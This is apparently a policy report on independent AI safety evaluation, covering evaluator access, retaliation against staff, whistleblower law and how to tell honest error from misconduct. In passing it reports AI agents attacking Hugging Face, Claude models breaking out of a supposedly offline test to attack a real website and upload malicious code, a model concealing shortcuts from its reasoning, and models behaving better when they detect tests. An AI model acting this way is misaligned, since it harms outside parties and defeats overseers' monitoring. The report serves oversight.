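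- **What employees say.** Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose that it declined and how this limits the conclusions.

Apollo considers the right to explain its own limits essential, and calls it "meta-transparency". This right improves on the terms of the monitoring review, but it helps less under the clause on employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks outside the agreed period. Apollo can't check the logs, so it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, readers learn that OpenAI would not attest to something, but perhaps not what it was. The engineer may also hesitate to speak, knowing that OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

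Critics soon said that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the promise an overstatement that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. Mowshowitz was glad of the pilot, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run one, but agreed that it fell short.

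### The argument over Apollo's access

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that this misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, its transcripts and monitors, and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

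According to Infobae, neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right. But Meinke's complaint is easy to check against Apollo's task. Records from one part of one training run could support the claim that this training did not reward subversion. They could not show whether models had attempted subversion during internal use, which those records don't cover. OpenAI has planned the assessment in two stages, so it could still give access to the rest. Nightingale's researchers predict that Apollo will probably have to report that it reached no conclusion.

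Chen's reply also shows the risk an evaluator takes by speaking up. Apollo used its freedom to describe its conditions, and a senior executive at the company that controls those conditions publicly expressed disappointment. The reprisal was mild and he was entitled to answer, but an evaluator with fewer friends or less money would have had more reason to worry about it. Apollo had written in September that it needed the same access as an employee, then accepted less in November as a first step. It may have judged that a limited view of OpenAI's training was better than none. The alternative was to refuse and leave the work to an organisation that would ask for less.

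### Anthropic and Faculty

In September Anthropic chose Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first evaluator under the new commitment. Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools, which gives it a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

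Under Anthropic's most recently stated terms, evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models operate and build a working relationship with it.

The right to approve a report is editorial control, which Amodei had said evaluators should be free of. Anthropic has a reasonable argument that new evaluators make more mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to correct those. Requiring approval from new evaluators also applies the control to the wrong firms. METR has already shown, most recently in November, that it will publish an unwelcome conclusion about Anthropic. A new firm has no such record, so readers have more need to know that its conclusions are independent. If Faculty counts as new, Anthropic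 can approve the reports of an evaluator whose parent company already does business with it.

### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, published its own minimum conditions in September. In its letter, the group asks for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI.

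Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as internal staff who assess similar risks, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer that refuses a request should give the evaluator a specific reason. Assessments should run continuously, because a company's models and monitoring change too quickly for occasional visits. The developer should also make a senior employee accountable for responding, and publish which recommendations it will adopt. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body.

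| | METR and Redwood on Hugging Face | METR and Redwood on monitoring | Apollo's pilot | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days | Three weeks | Four months | Continuous |
| Scope | Seven questions, fixed dates | Monitoring system as of July 21 | Four claims, agreed models and periods | Monitoring, security controls and alignment, at minimum |
| Staff | Nine researchers | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI authorises | Same footing as internal risk assessors |
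| Public output | Detailed report | Broad summary | Two reports | Detailed report every quarter |
| Grounds for redaction | Anything non-public | Sensitive information | Confidential information, not bad news as such | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
| Can evaluators disclose redactions? | Yes, mostly in agreed wording | Not independently | Yes, with their effect | Yes, if material |

Redaction terms have moved a good way towards the proposal, and access terms have moved less. One would expect this from a company worried about its secrets, because it can be generous about publication if it controls what evaluators learn. Editorial independence is less useful to an evaluator who has not seen the important evidence.

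Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to write into a contract, because a developer can retaliate simply by choosing a different evaluator next year and saying, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted fresh expertise. Charnock and colleagues warn that one-off reviews also let a developer invite scrutiny when it expects a good result. A continuous arrangement reduces both problems because the developer decides less often whether to have the evaluator back. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and the plant's owner has no say in whether they return, a protection that AI evaluators currently lack.

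### Pressures that contracts don't cover

Evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff for months tend to become friends with them. They start to see a shortcut as reasonable and to think about who will be in trouble if it appears in a report. Charnock et al. suggest that non-embedded colleagues periodically review the findings and that evaluators rotate between assessments.

Rotation has a limited effect in a field of a few dozen organisations, where the same people advise one another, work together and review one another's drafts. For example, Buck, a Redwood researcher who posts under his first name, credits conversations with Cotra for many of his ideas about outside risk assessment, and Cotra investigated OpenAI with Buck's colleague Greenblatt. These ties are not improper, and the conversations probably improve the work, but two evaluators who agree may not have reached their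 opinions independently.

The prospect of a job with a developer also puts pressure on evaluators. Developers value their skills and can usually pay more than a nonprofit, and a researcher hoping to work for a developer may not want to be known there for a damaging report. Charnock and colleagues propose a cooling-off period before evaluators join a company they have assessed, or a competitor. Banking supervisors and auditors already have such rules. The restriction would be harder on AI evaluators, because a researcher barred from the main developers would have few comparable employers left, and some good people might avoid evaluation altogether. Disclosing job talks would be an easier first step.

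A developer can also try to buy the evaluator outright. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence that Goodfire values its independence. Other evaluators' owners and investors might choose differently, and they would have to weigh the offer while the assessment was under way.

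Evaluators depend less on access to a developer when they have other work. Buck writes that Redwood would not want to lose its official relationships with developers but would survive without them. This is one reason to be wary of the proposed ban on working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets but leave an embedded team dependent on a single company.

### Judging from facts that readers can't see

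Evaluators may also have to withhold the facts behind their conclusions. Buck distinguishes assessments that state those facts from assessments that amount to "based on private facts, things look ok". He calls the second kind "evidence-laundering", a provisional name that he doesn't mean as an insult. These assessments give the public a judgement it could not otherwise have had, and they let the developer keep its secrets. But readers have to trust reasoning they can't check, from an evaluator that needs future access.

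Evaluators sometimes protect developers in a milder way, by making them hard to compare. According to Buck, METR did this deliberately in its Frontier Risk Report on four companies. Companies share more when a bad answer won't appear next to their name, but they also feel little pressure to do better than the others.

An evaluator who doesn't get enough access can either give a best guess about the missing information or mark the developer down for withholding it. Buck points out that if the evaluator guesses, a developer with surprisingly poor practices does better by staying silent. Marking developers down rewards openness but can produce scores that insiders know are wrong. AI Lab Watch, a site that rated developers, gave Google a low mark for security because Google had disclosed little, and some Google DeepMind employees thought the ratings less credible as a result.

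In theory, an assessor who scores silent developers by best guess already penalises silence. Suppose five developers deserve scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and the assessor knows the spread but not who has which score. A silent developer gets the average, 60. The two best therefore disclose, and the average for the remaining three falls to 40. The developer at 60 now gains by disclosing, which lowers the average to 30, and the one at 40 then discloses too. Only the worst stays silent, so its silence reveals its score. This fails in practice because a developer with good safeguards may also stay silent, to protect a trade secret or on a lawyer's advice. The assessor can't tell it from a poor developer, so a poor developer that stays silent can get a better score than it deserves.

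Evaluators can avoid some of this by giving two verdicts, one on what they believe and one on what the developer has shown. METR did so when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but called the published evidence inadequate. The same approach would suit Apollo's pilot. If Apollo reports only that it couldn't reach a conclusion, OpenAI loses little, because "inconclusive" sounds neutral. OpenAI would have a reason to provide more access next time if Apollo also said that OpenAI has not shown its models to be free of subversion, and named the access it would have needed to reach a conclusion.

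## Do AI companies reward or punish staff who help outsiders find faults?

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees to tell them which logs exist and which results their colleagues distrust. Without that help, evaluators may not know what to ask for and could miss a fault. In October 2026 METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. How frankly employees would speak depends partly on the consequences they could face.

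### Shares, deadlines and approvals

Developers typically pay researchers partly in shares. Anthropic says independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and by that standard the employees who run a developer's own tests aren't independent.

Employees who own shares in their company probably have less to fear from a fall in the share price than from losing the shares altogether. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a damaging report cut the company's value by 1%, and most criticism of an evaluation would do much less harm than that. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he had to choose between keeping nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned and staying free to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he refused to sign a lifelong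 promise not to disparage OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

Release deadlines also discourage employees from looking for faults, because a fault found just before a release may hold up everyone else's work. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by twenty House Democrats, which cites The New York Times.

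Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, made a similar complaint when he resigned in 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Neither episode shows that OpenAI punished anyone for a warning, but employees who expect their managers to overrule them have little reason to spend time helping an evaluator.

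An employee who finds a weak evaluation usually needs the company's approval to publish the finding. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several reasons why companies hold safety research back. The research may help competitors build more capable models, or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. These reasons are legitimate, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell when a company is withholding a result to avoid embarrassment.

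There is even less evidence about promotion. Developers say little publicly about how they promote safety researchers, and no study seems to compare the careers of employees who helped outsiders with those of colleagues who didn't. Managers probably reward work that gets a model released, as they do in most software companies, but this is a guess.

### Why a developer might welcome bad news

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues identified three commercial reasons for a company to do safety research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. A developer would want evaluations that let it credibly claim its systems were safe. It would also want to design them itself, perhaps so that they looked rigorous but were easy to pass. Outside confirmation makes the claim more credible, because customers and regulators have less reason to suspect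 an easy test. An employee who helps an outside evaluator test thoroughly may therefore be helping the company too.

Faults are also easier to fix when someone finds them early. According to the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by October. OpenAI also said that its new monitors flagged the Hugging Face attack more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The test favored the monitors, since OpenAI already knew what they needed to find. Still, OpenAI might have had similar monitors in place before July if executives had acted on the two employees' warnings.

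Many employees also care about safety for its own sake, a motive that Delaney and colleagues left out of their analysis because they couldn't tell how it would affect company decisions. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help slow AI development. One of them, OpenAI's Jasmine Wang, guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading developers. Signing a letter with a thousand other people is much safer than helping an outsider criticise your own employer's evaluation, so far fewer employees would probably help.

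Some of these incentives have become stronger since 2024. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nine were about safety evaluations and none was about the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, a topic the researchers didn't expect companies to become much more interested in. Two years later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together. California has also made it illegal for large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, so an undetected error in a system card could now have legal consequences. Anthropic employees with doubts about an evaluation can now tell METR's staff, who have desks there.

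### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had worked on a 2025 paper about chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Balesni and Korbak led it before they joined OpenAI. The paper argued that companies should preserve people's ability to see how AI agents make decisions, because it helps people catch misbehaviour. At OpenAI, Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and he says he raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. Balesni also worked on the investigation. He was trying to get companies to agree not to build models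 whose reasoning people couldn't read, and he shared a proposal for this with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood. Balesni says he first removed company secrets and got OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about it. Wang had campaigned for slower AI development, and the researchers' letter credits her with coining the term "pacing" for it.

On September 1 The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security team asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to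 disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

Korbak and Balesni describe different explanations for their firings. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI didn't specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

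Wang says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had access for recruiting work and says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman then said the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes the reason for her dismissal even less clear. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking to The Information.

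OpenAI's research leaders responded on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They also wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

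OpenAI's account is plausible. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets, and Anthropic likewise tells employees not to share model architectures with METR. The dismissals also followed the arrest of an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), so OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous about security. Korbak had posted publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad to be allowed to say so, which suggests the company had tolerated a good deal of criticism.

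The researchers' account is plausible too, because OpenAI removed three prominent internal advocates of monitoring at once and has not publicly identified a document or message that any of them mishandled. Part of Balesni wishes a third explanation were true, that it was only a badly run investigation by paranoid people short of sleep, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

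The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR, but METR was among the evaluators that signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

It remains unclear what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, which rules they broke, and whether colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs. The House Democrats asked OpenAI several of these questions on October 29 and requested answers by November 13, but no reply seems to be public.

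### Why an unexplained dismissal deters people

OpenAI's remaining employees mostly can't tell which account is right, and both give them a reason to avoid evaluators. If OpenAI fired the three for their safety work, anyone who does similar work is at risk. If it fired them for breaking confidentiality rules, even the person it had appointed to deal with METR misjudged what the rules allowed, and a less experienced colleague could easily do the same. But if the violation was too flagrant to commit by accident, careful employees have nothing to fear, though they won't know this unless OpenAI tells them.

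Suppose an engineer has $1 million in shares that she would lose if OpenAI fired her. She thinks there is a 2% chance that sending an ordinary message to an evaluator would break some rule and get her fired. Sending it has an expected cost of $20,000, and she gains nothing personally. If a clear written rule reduced the chance to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $1,000, and she might send it out of conscience alone.

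Korbak says former colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a grievance, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But one would expect the effect he describes.

OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable and protects the people it dismisses. It could still have given each researcher a written reason and let them decide whether to publish it. But a company may have learned not to give such reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024 over an alleged leak, says the company told him exactly what it fired him for. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks giving this reason made OpenAI look worse.

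A dispute over a firing can be hard to resolve even when the company gives a reason. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation.

In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Anthropic already has such a rule. Its staff are to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures, so an Anthropic engineer has a fair idea of what is off limits. But excluding architectures is significant, because a model's architecture can determine whether anyone can read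 its reasoning, which was what worried the researchers at OpenAI.

### Exit agreements and whistleblowing policies

Former employees can be especially useful to an outside critic because they know how a company runs its tests and no longer depend on it for their salary. OpenAI's old exit agreements barred them from disparaging the company, but OpenAI says it voided those terms for all current and former employees in May 2024, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). A former employee can now say publicly that an evaluation was weak, but may still have to withhold the confidential evidence that would prove it.

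The dispute continued after OpenAI withdrew the terms. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Whistleblowers also told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI that the agreements might be keeping employees from going to regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblowing policy protected reports to any government agency.

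In mid-2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers to have published its whistleblowing policy, and only after pressure over its exit agreements. Others may have followed since. Publishing a policy would let job applicants compare employers and let outsiders see whether it mentions evaluators. It needn't reveal trade secrets, so companies have little reason to keep it private.

### What the law protects

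California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, contains the most relevant protection now in force. Under the text on FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include outside evaluators, so this section wouldn't protect an engineer for reporting a fault to one, such as METR.

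The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. It excludes contractors, whom developers often hire to test models, and it doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large developer, though employees can also sue for damages.

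SB 53 protects any employee from retaliation for telling the government about a developer's materially false or misleading statement on catastrophic risk. This would help someone who knew that a system card had concealed a failed biological-weapons test more than someone who thought the test was honest but too easy.

The burden of proof is also fairly favourable to an employee who sues. If she shows that her protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Korbak's messages to METR probably wouldn't count as protected reports, but his warnings to OpenAI's managers about losing the ability to monitor models might, if they described a large enough danger. A court case could also force OpenAI to explain the dismissals in more detail than it has.

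The US Congress is considering broader protection in the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which would cover contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It would protect reports about a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", without California's threshold of 50 casualties. Employees who won their cases would get their jobs back and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Senator Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

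The bill doesn't mention outside evaluators either, but it does protect reports to an individual "working for the employer" who the employee reasonably believes has authority to investigate. A paid evaluator inside the company might fit that description, but an unpaid nonprofit such as METR would be less likely to. Oddly, employees would then take a greater risk by talking to the more financially independent evaluator.

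| Who the employee tells | SB 53's catastrophic-risk protection | Federal bill, still pending |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Protected | Protected |
| Member of Congress | Unclear | Protected |
| Manager or internal investigator | Protected | Protected |
| Evaluator working inside the company | Not listed | Arguable if paid |
| Uninvited researcher or journalist | Not listed | Not listed |

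California's AI whistleblower law doesn't specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, so it is unclear whether the law covers disclosures to Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act may also protect employees of publicly traded companies if their disclosure involves securities fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.

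AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. That would help in an emergency, but it would do little for an employee who just wants to suggest that an evaluator look at a different set of logs, which is a much more common way to help. To protect that employee, a developer could promise in writing not to punish staff for giving an invited evaluator any information within the agreed scope. The developer would give up very little by promising this, because it has already agreed to let the evaluator see that information.

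## How are honest failures told apart from misconduct, and why does it matter to critics?

Someone who finds a wrong safety result has to decide whether to call it an error or misconduct. A second test may be enough to show that a score is wrong, but saying that the company falsified it is an accusation about people's intentions and may end in court. Academic science has rules for separating error from misconduct, and there is some evidence on how well they work.

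### The federal definition

The Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) contains the most detailed US rules, which cover biomedical and behavioural research funded by federal health agencies. The rules define research misconduct as fabrication (making up data), falsification or plagiarism, and exclude honest error and differences of opinion. Falsification includes omitting data so that the record misrepresents the research, so selective reporting can count as misconduct.

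A finding of misconduct requires more than a wrong result. The researcher must have departed significantly from the accepted practices of the field, and done so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Recklessness means indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, so ordinary carelessness doesn't qualify. The institution must prove misconduct on the balance of probabilities and consider any credible evidence of honest error.

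The rules do not define honest error. The department had proposed defining it as "a mistake made in good faith", according to National Law Review, but dropped the definition after commenters said it added no clarity. It also dropped a plan to stop universities from accepting honest error as an explanation before a full investigation. A university can therefore clear a researcher during the inquiry, a preliminary stage that should take no more than 90 days.

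The university investigates first, and the federal Office of Research Integrity then reviews the investigation. The university has a conflict of interest, because a finding of misconduct embarrasses it too. The rules try to limit this conflict by excluding investigators with personal or financial ties to the people involved. They also require the university to take reasonable steps to protect accusers from retaliation, including accusers who turn out to be wrong, if the accusation was reasonable given what they knew.

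To trigger the process, a critic has to take the allegation directly to a university or federal official, so a critic who only posts online can't count on an investigation. The law firm Hinckley Allen thinks the department added the requirement to report directly because of the sharp increase in allegations on X and PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers.

### What happens to scientists who make honest mistakes

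Retractions give some evidence of whether scientists treat error and misconduct differently. *The career effects of scandal* (Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, 2017) compared faculty members who had a retraction with similar scientists who had none. Citations to the first group's earlier, unretracted papers fell by 10% on average, which suggests that readers lowered their opinion of that work. Eminent scientists lost more than less distinguished ones after retractions for misconduct, but status made no detectable difference after retractions for honest mistakes.

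In *The Retraction Penalty* (2013), which covered all scientific fields, Susan Feng Lu and colleagues found that after a retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year compared with closely matched papers. They found no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves. This is consistent with readers forgiving mistakes that authors admit, but it doesn't prove that admitting them protects anyone, because people who report their own errors may have made smaller ones or already had better reputations.

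Readers have good reason to be suspicious of an unexplained retraction. Ferric Fang, Grant Steen and Arturo Casadevall (2012) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and attributed 67.4% of the retractions to misconduct and 21.3% to error. From those figures alone, the chance that an unexplained retraction involved misconduct is about three in four. Fang and his colleagues also found that some retraction notices had disguised fraud with vague or misleading wording, which makes it harder for readers to believe an honest author.

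Scientists who make honest errors tend to expect more damage to their reputations than they suffer. Mohammad Hosseini and colleagues (2018) interviewed 14 scientists who had retracted papers over unintentional mistakes. All had worried about their reputations, often with considerable stress, but all said the retraction had done no damage, and some thought it had helped. Most had asked only for a correction, but the journal's editors had insisted on a retraction. Scientists whose careers had suffered may have been less willing to be interviewed, so the typical outcome is probably somewhat worse.

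Academia's formal rules therefore exempt honest error from punishment almost completely, and in practice authors who come forward and explain their mistakes mostly escape it too. Fear of punishment still deters researchers from reporting mistakes, because they don't know how people will react.

### No definition and no judge for safety evaluations

The federal rules don't cover safety evaluations that developers fund themselves. AI developers have no agreed definition of misconduct in such evaluations, and no body exists to obtain the records and decide whether a wrong result was an honest mistake. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems, according to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*. But consumer protection law deals with what a company told the public, and it wasn't designed to settle whether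 someone chose a fair baseline for a virology test.

Copying the academic definition of misconduct wouldn't solve the problem of telling it apart from honest failure, because that definition depends on a field's accepted practices. In Navaie's pilot, only one alignment paper in ten met his standard for complete reporting. If nearly everyone's reports are incomplete, a developer that leaves things out hasn't departed from accepted practice. Safety researchers would first have to agree on what a proper report contains, which is a reason to care about reporting standards such as STREAM even if nobody enforces them.

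Known cases range from faults that nobody could reasonably have avoided to misconduct under any definition. The most innocent faults come from limits of the method. If a model recognises a test and behaves better than it would in real use, a developer can run the test properly, report the score accurately and still be wrong about the danger. Nobody is to blame for this as long as the report mentions the possibility.

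Carelessness is somewhat worse. Anthropic's inaccurate statement about its staff survey was probably an easy mistake to make, since METR repeated it before noticing the error. Anthropic's failure to notice its contractors' chats with unfiltered models is harder to excuse. Nothing public suggests that either lapse was intentional, but a company that assesses catastrophic risk should know where its unfiltered models are running.

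Selective reporting is harder to identify from outside. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its name for a system card. The year before, at a summit in Seoul, it had promised to be open about its models' capabilities and its risk assessments, according to Fortune (2025). Google said it had tested the model before release, and it published a card some weeks later. Readers had no way to tell whether the card was late because of slow paperwork or because someone disliked the results.

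There seems to be no proven case of an AI developer fabricating a safety evaluation, but Volkswagen's emissions deception shows what one might look like. Software in its diesel cars reduced emissions only when it detected a laboratory test. After outside researchers measured much higher emissions on the road, the company spent over a year blaming technical issues and unexpected driving conditions, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation (2015). It admitted the deception only when regulators made clear that they would not approve its next models. Until then, its explanations sounded much like an honest company's.

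### Four failures in 200, or sixteen

Suppose a developer reports that its model gave dangerous help in 4 of 200 trials. An outsider runs what appears to be the same test and counts 16 failures in 200. (This example is invented.) Together they have 20 failures in 400 trials, or 5%. If the true failure rate were the same in both tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be:

√(0.05 × 0.95 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0218

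The observed difference is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06, so:

z = 0.06 ÷ 0.0218 ≈ 2.75

In a single comparison, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.6% of the time. If the outsider ran 20 independent comparisons and published only the most striking, chance alone would produce at least one such gap about 11% of the time. Critics can report selectively too, so the outsider should disclose how many comparisons it ran.

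If the gap isn't luck, the two tests differed in some way that can't be identified from the numbers alone. The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint that refused more often, or the prompts may have differed. Suppose 40 of the outsider's 200 prompts disguised the request as fiction, which the developer never tried, and these produced 13 of the 16 failures. The other 160 prompts produced 3, or 1.9%, which is almost exactly the developer's rate. Both results would then be correct, and the two sides would be disagreeing about whether people who want dangerous help are likely to disguise their requests, which counts as a difference of opinion under the federal rules.

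The developer might also have run the test several times and published the best result. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the gap if the true rate is 8%, because only about one run in 3,700 would produce 4 failures or fewer. The developer could easily have produced the gap by trying several sets of prompts and reporting the most flattering result, or by discarding inconvenient failures as invalid trials. Finally, someone could have made up the number.

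Each explanation would leave different records:

| Explanation | Records that would help to confirm it |
|---|---|
| Different checkpoint | Identifiers and dates for both checkpoints, and a rerun on each |
| Different prompts or settings | The full prompts, the settings and the failures for each type of prompt |
| Different scoring | Every answer with its score, and the scoring rules in force at the time |
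| Selective reporting | A log of every run, a list of discarded trials and a test plan written beforehand |
| Fabrication | Transcripts and computing records that are missing or don't match the published count |

The first two are the easiest to check, and an outsider should ask about them before suspecting anything worse. The last two need much deeper access. METR's proposal for investigating misbehaviour by AI agents includes complete transcripts, the ability to run the models and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Interviews would help here too, because a log can show that someone discarded a dozen failures but may not show whether the server had crashed during those trials or the person just didn't like the results.

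Under the federal research rules, a scientist's refusal to provide relevant records they claim to have is evidence of misconduct. A developer can refuse an outsider's request for records without that consequence. It may have a good reason, since transcripts of dangerous answers are themselves dangerous, but a developer with something to hide can give the same reason.

Without the records, the outsider should publish both counts and the conditions of its own test, and say that it doesn't know why the counts differ. This is enough reason not to rely on the 2% figure until someone explains the gap. It is also safer legally, because critics who disclose their facts and don't guess at motives are harder to sue successfully, as the Data Colada case suggests.

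### What followed the disclosures of 2026

Several developers volunteered accounts of their own mistakes in 2026. In October, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a training run in which Google penalised a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. The model then mentioned shortcuts less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google presented the mistake as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The mistake hurt nobody outside the company, and no regulator seems to have objected.

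OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face was less voluntary. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and contacted the FBI before OpenAI said on July 21 that its own models were responsible. OpenAI still gave more detail than it had to. CNA reports that no general US law requires developers to reveal dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm.

The disclosure soon helped another developer. On July 23 Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own hacking tests, found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and stopped all such tests the same day. It reported three incidents, the earliest from April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

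By September, Anthropic had scanned 481 million transcripts and identified four cases, all in tests that the same partner had built, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another uploaded malicious code to a public software library.

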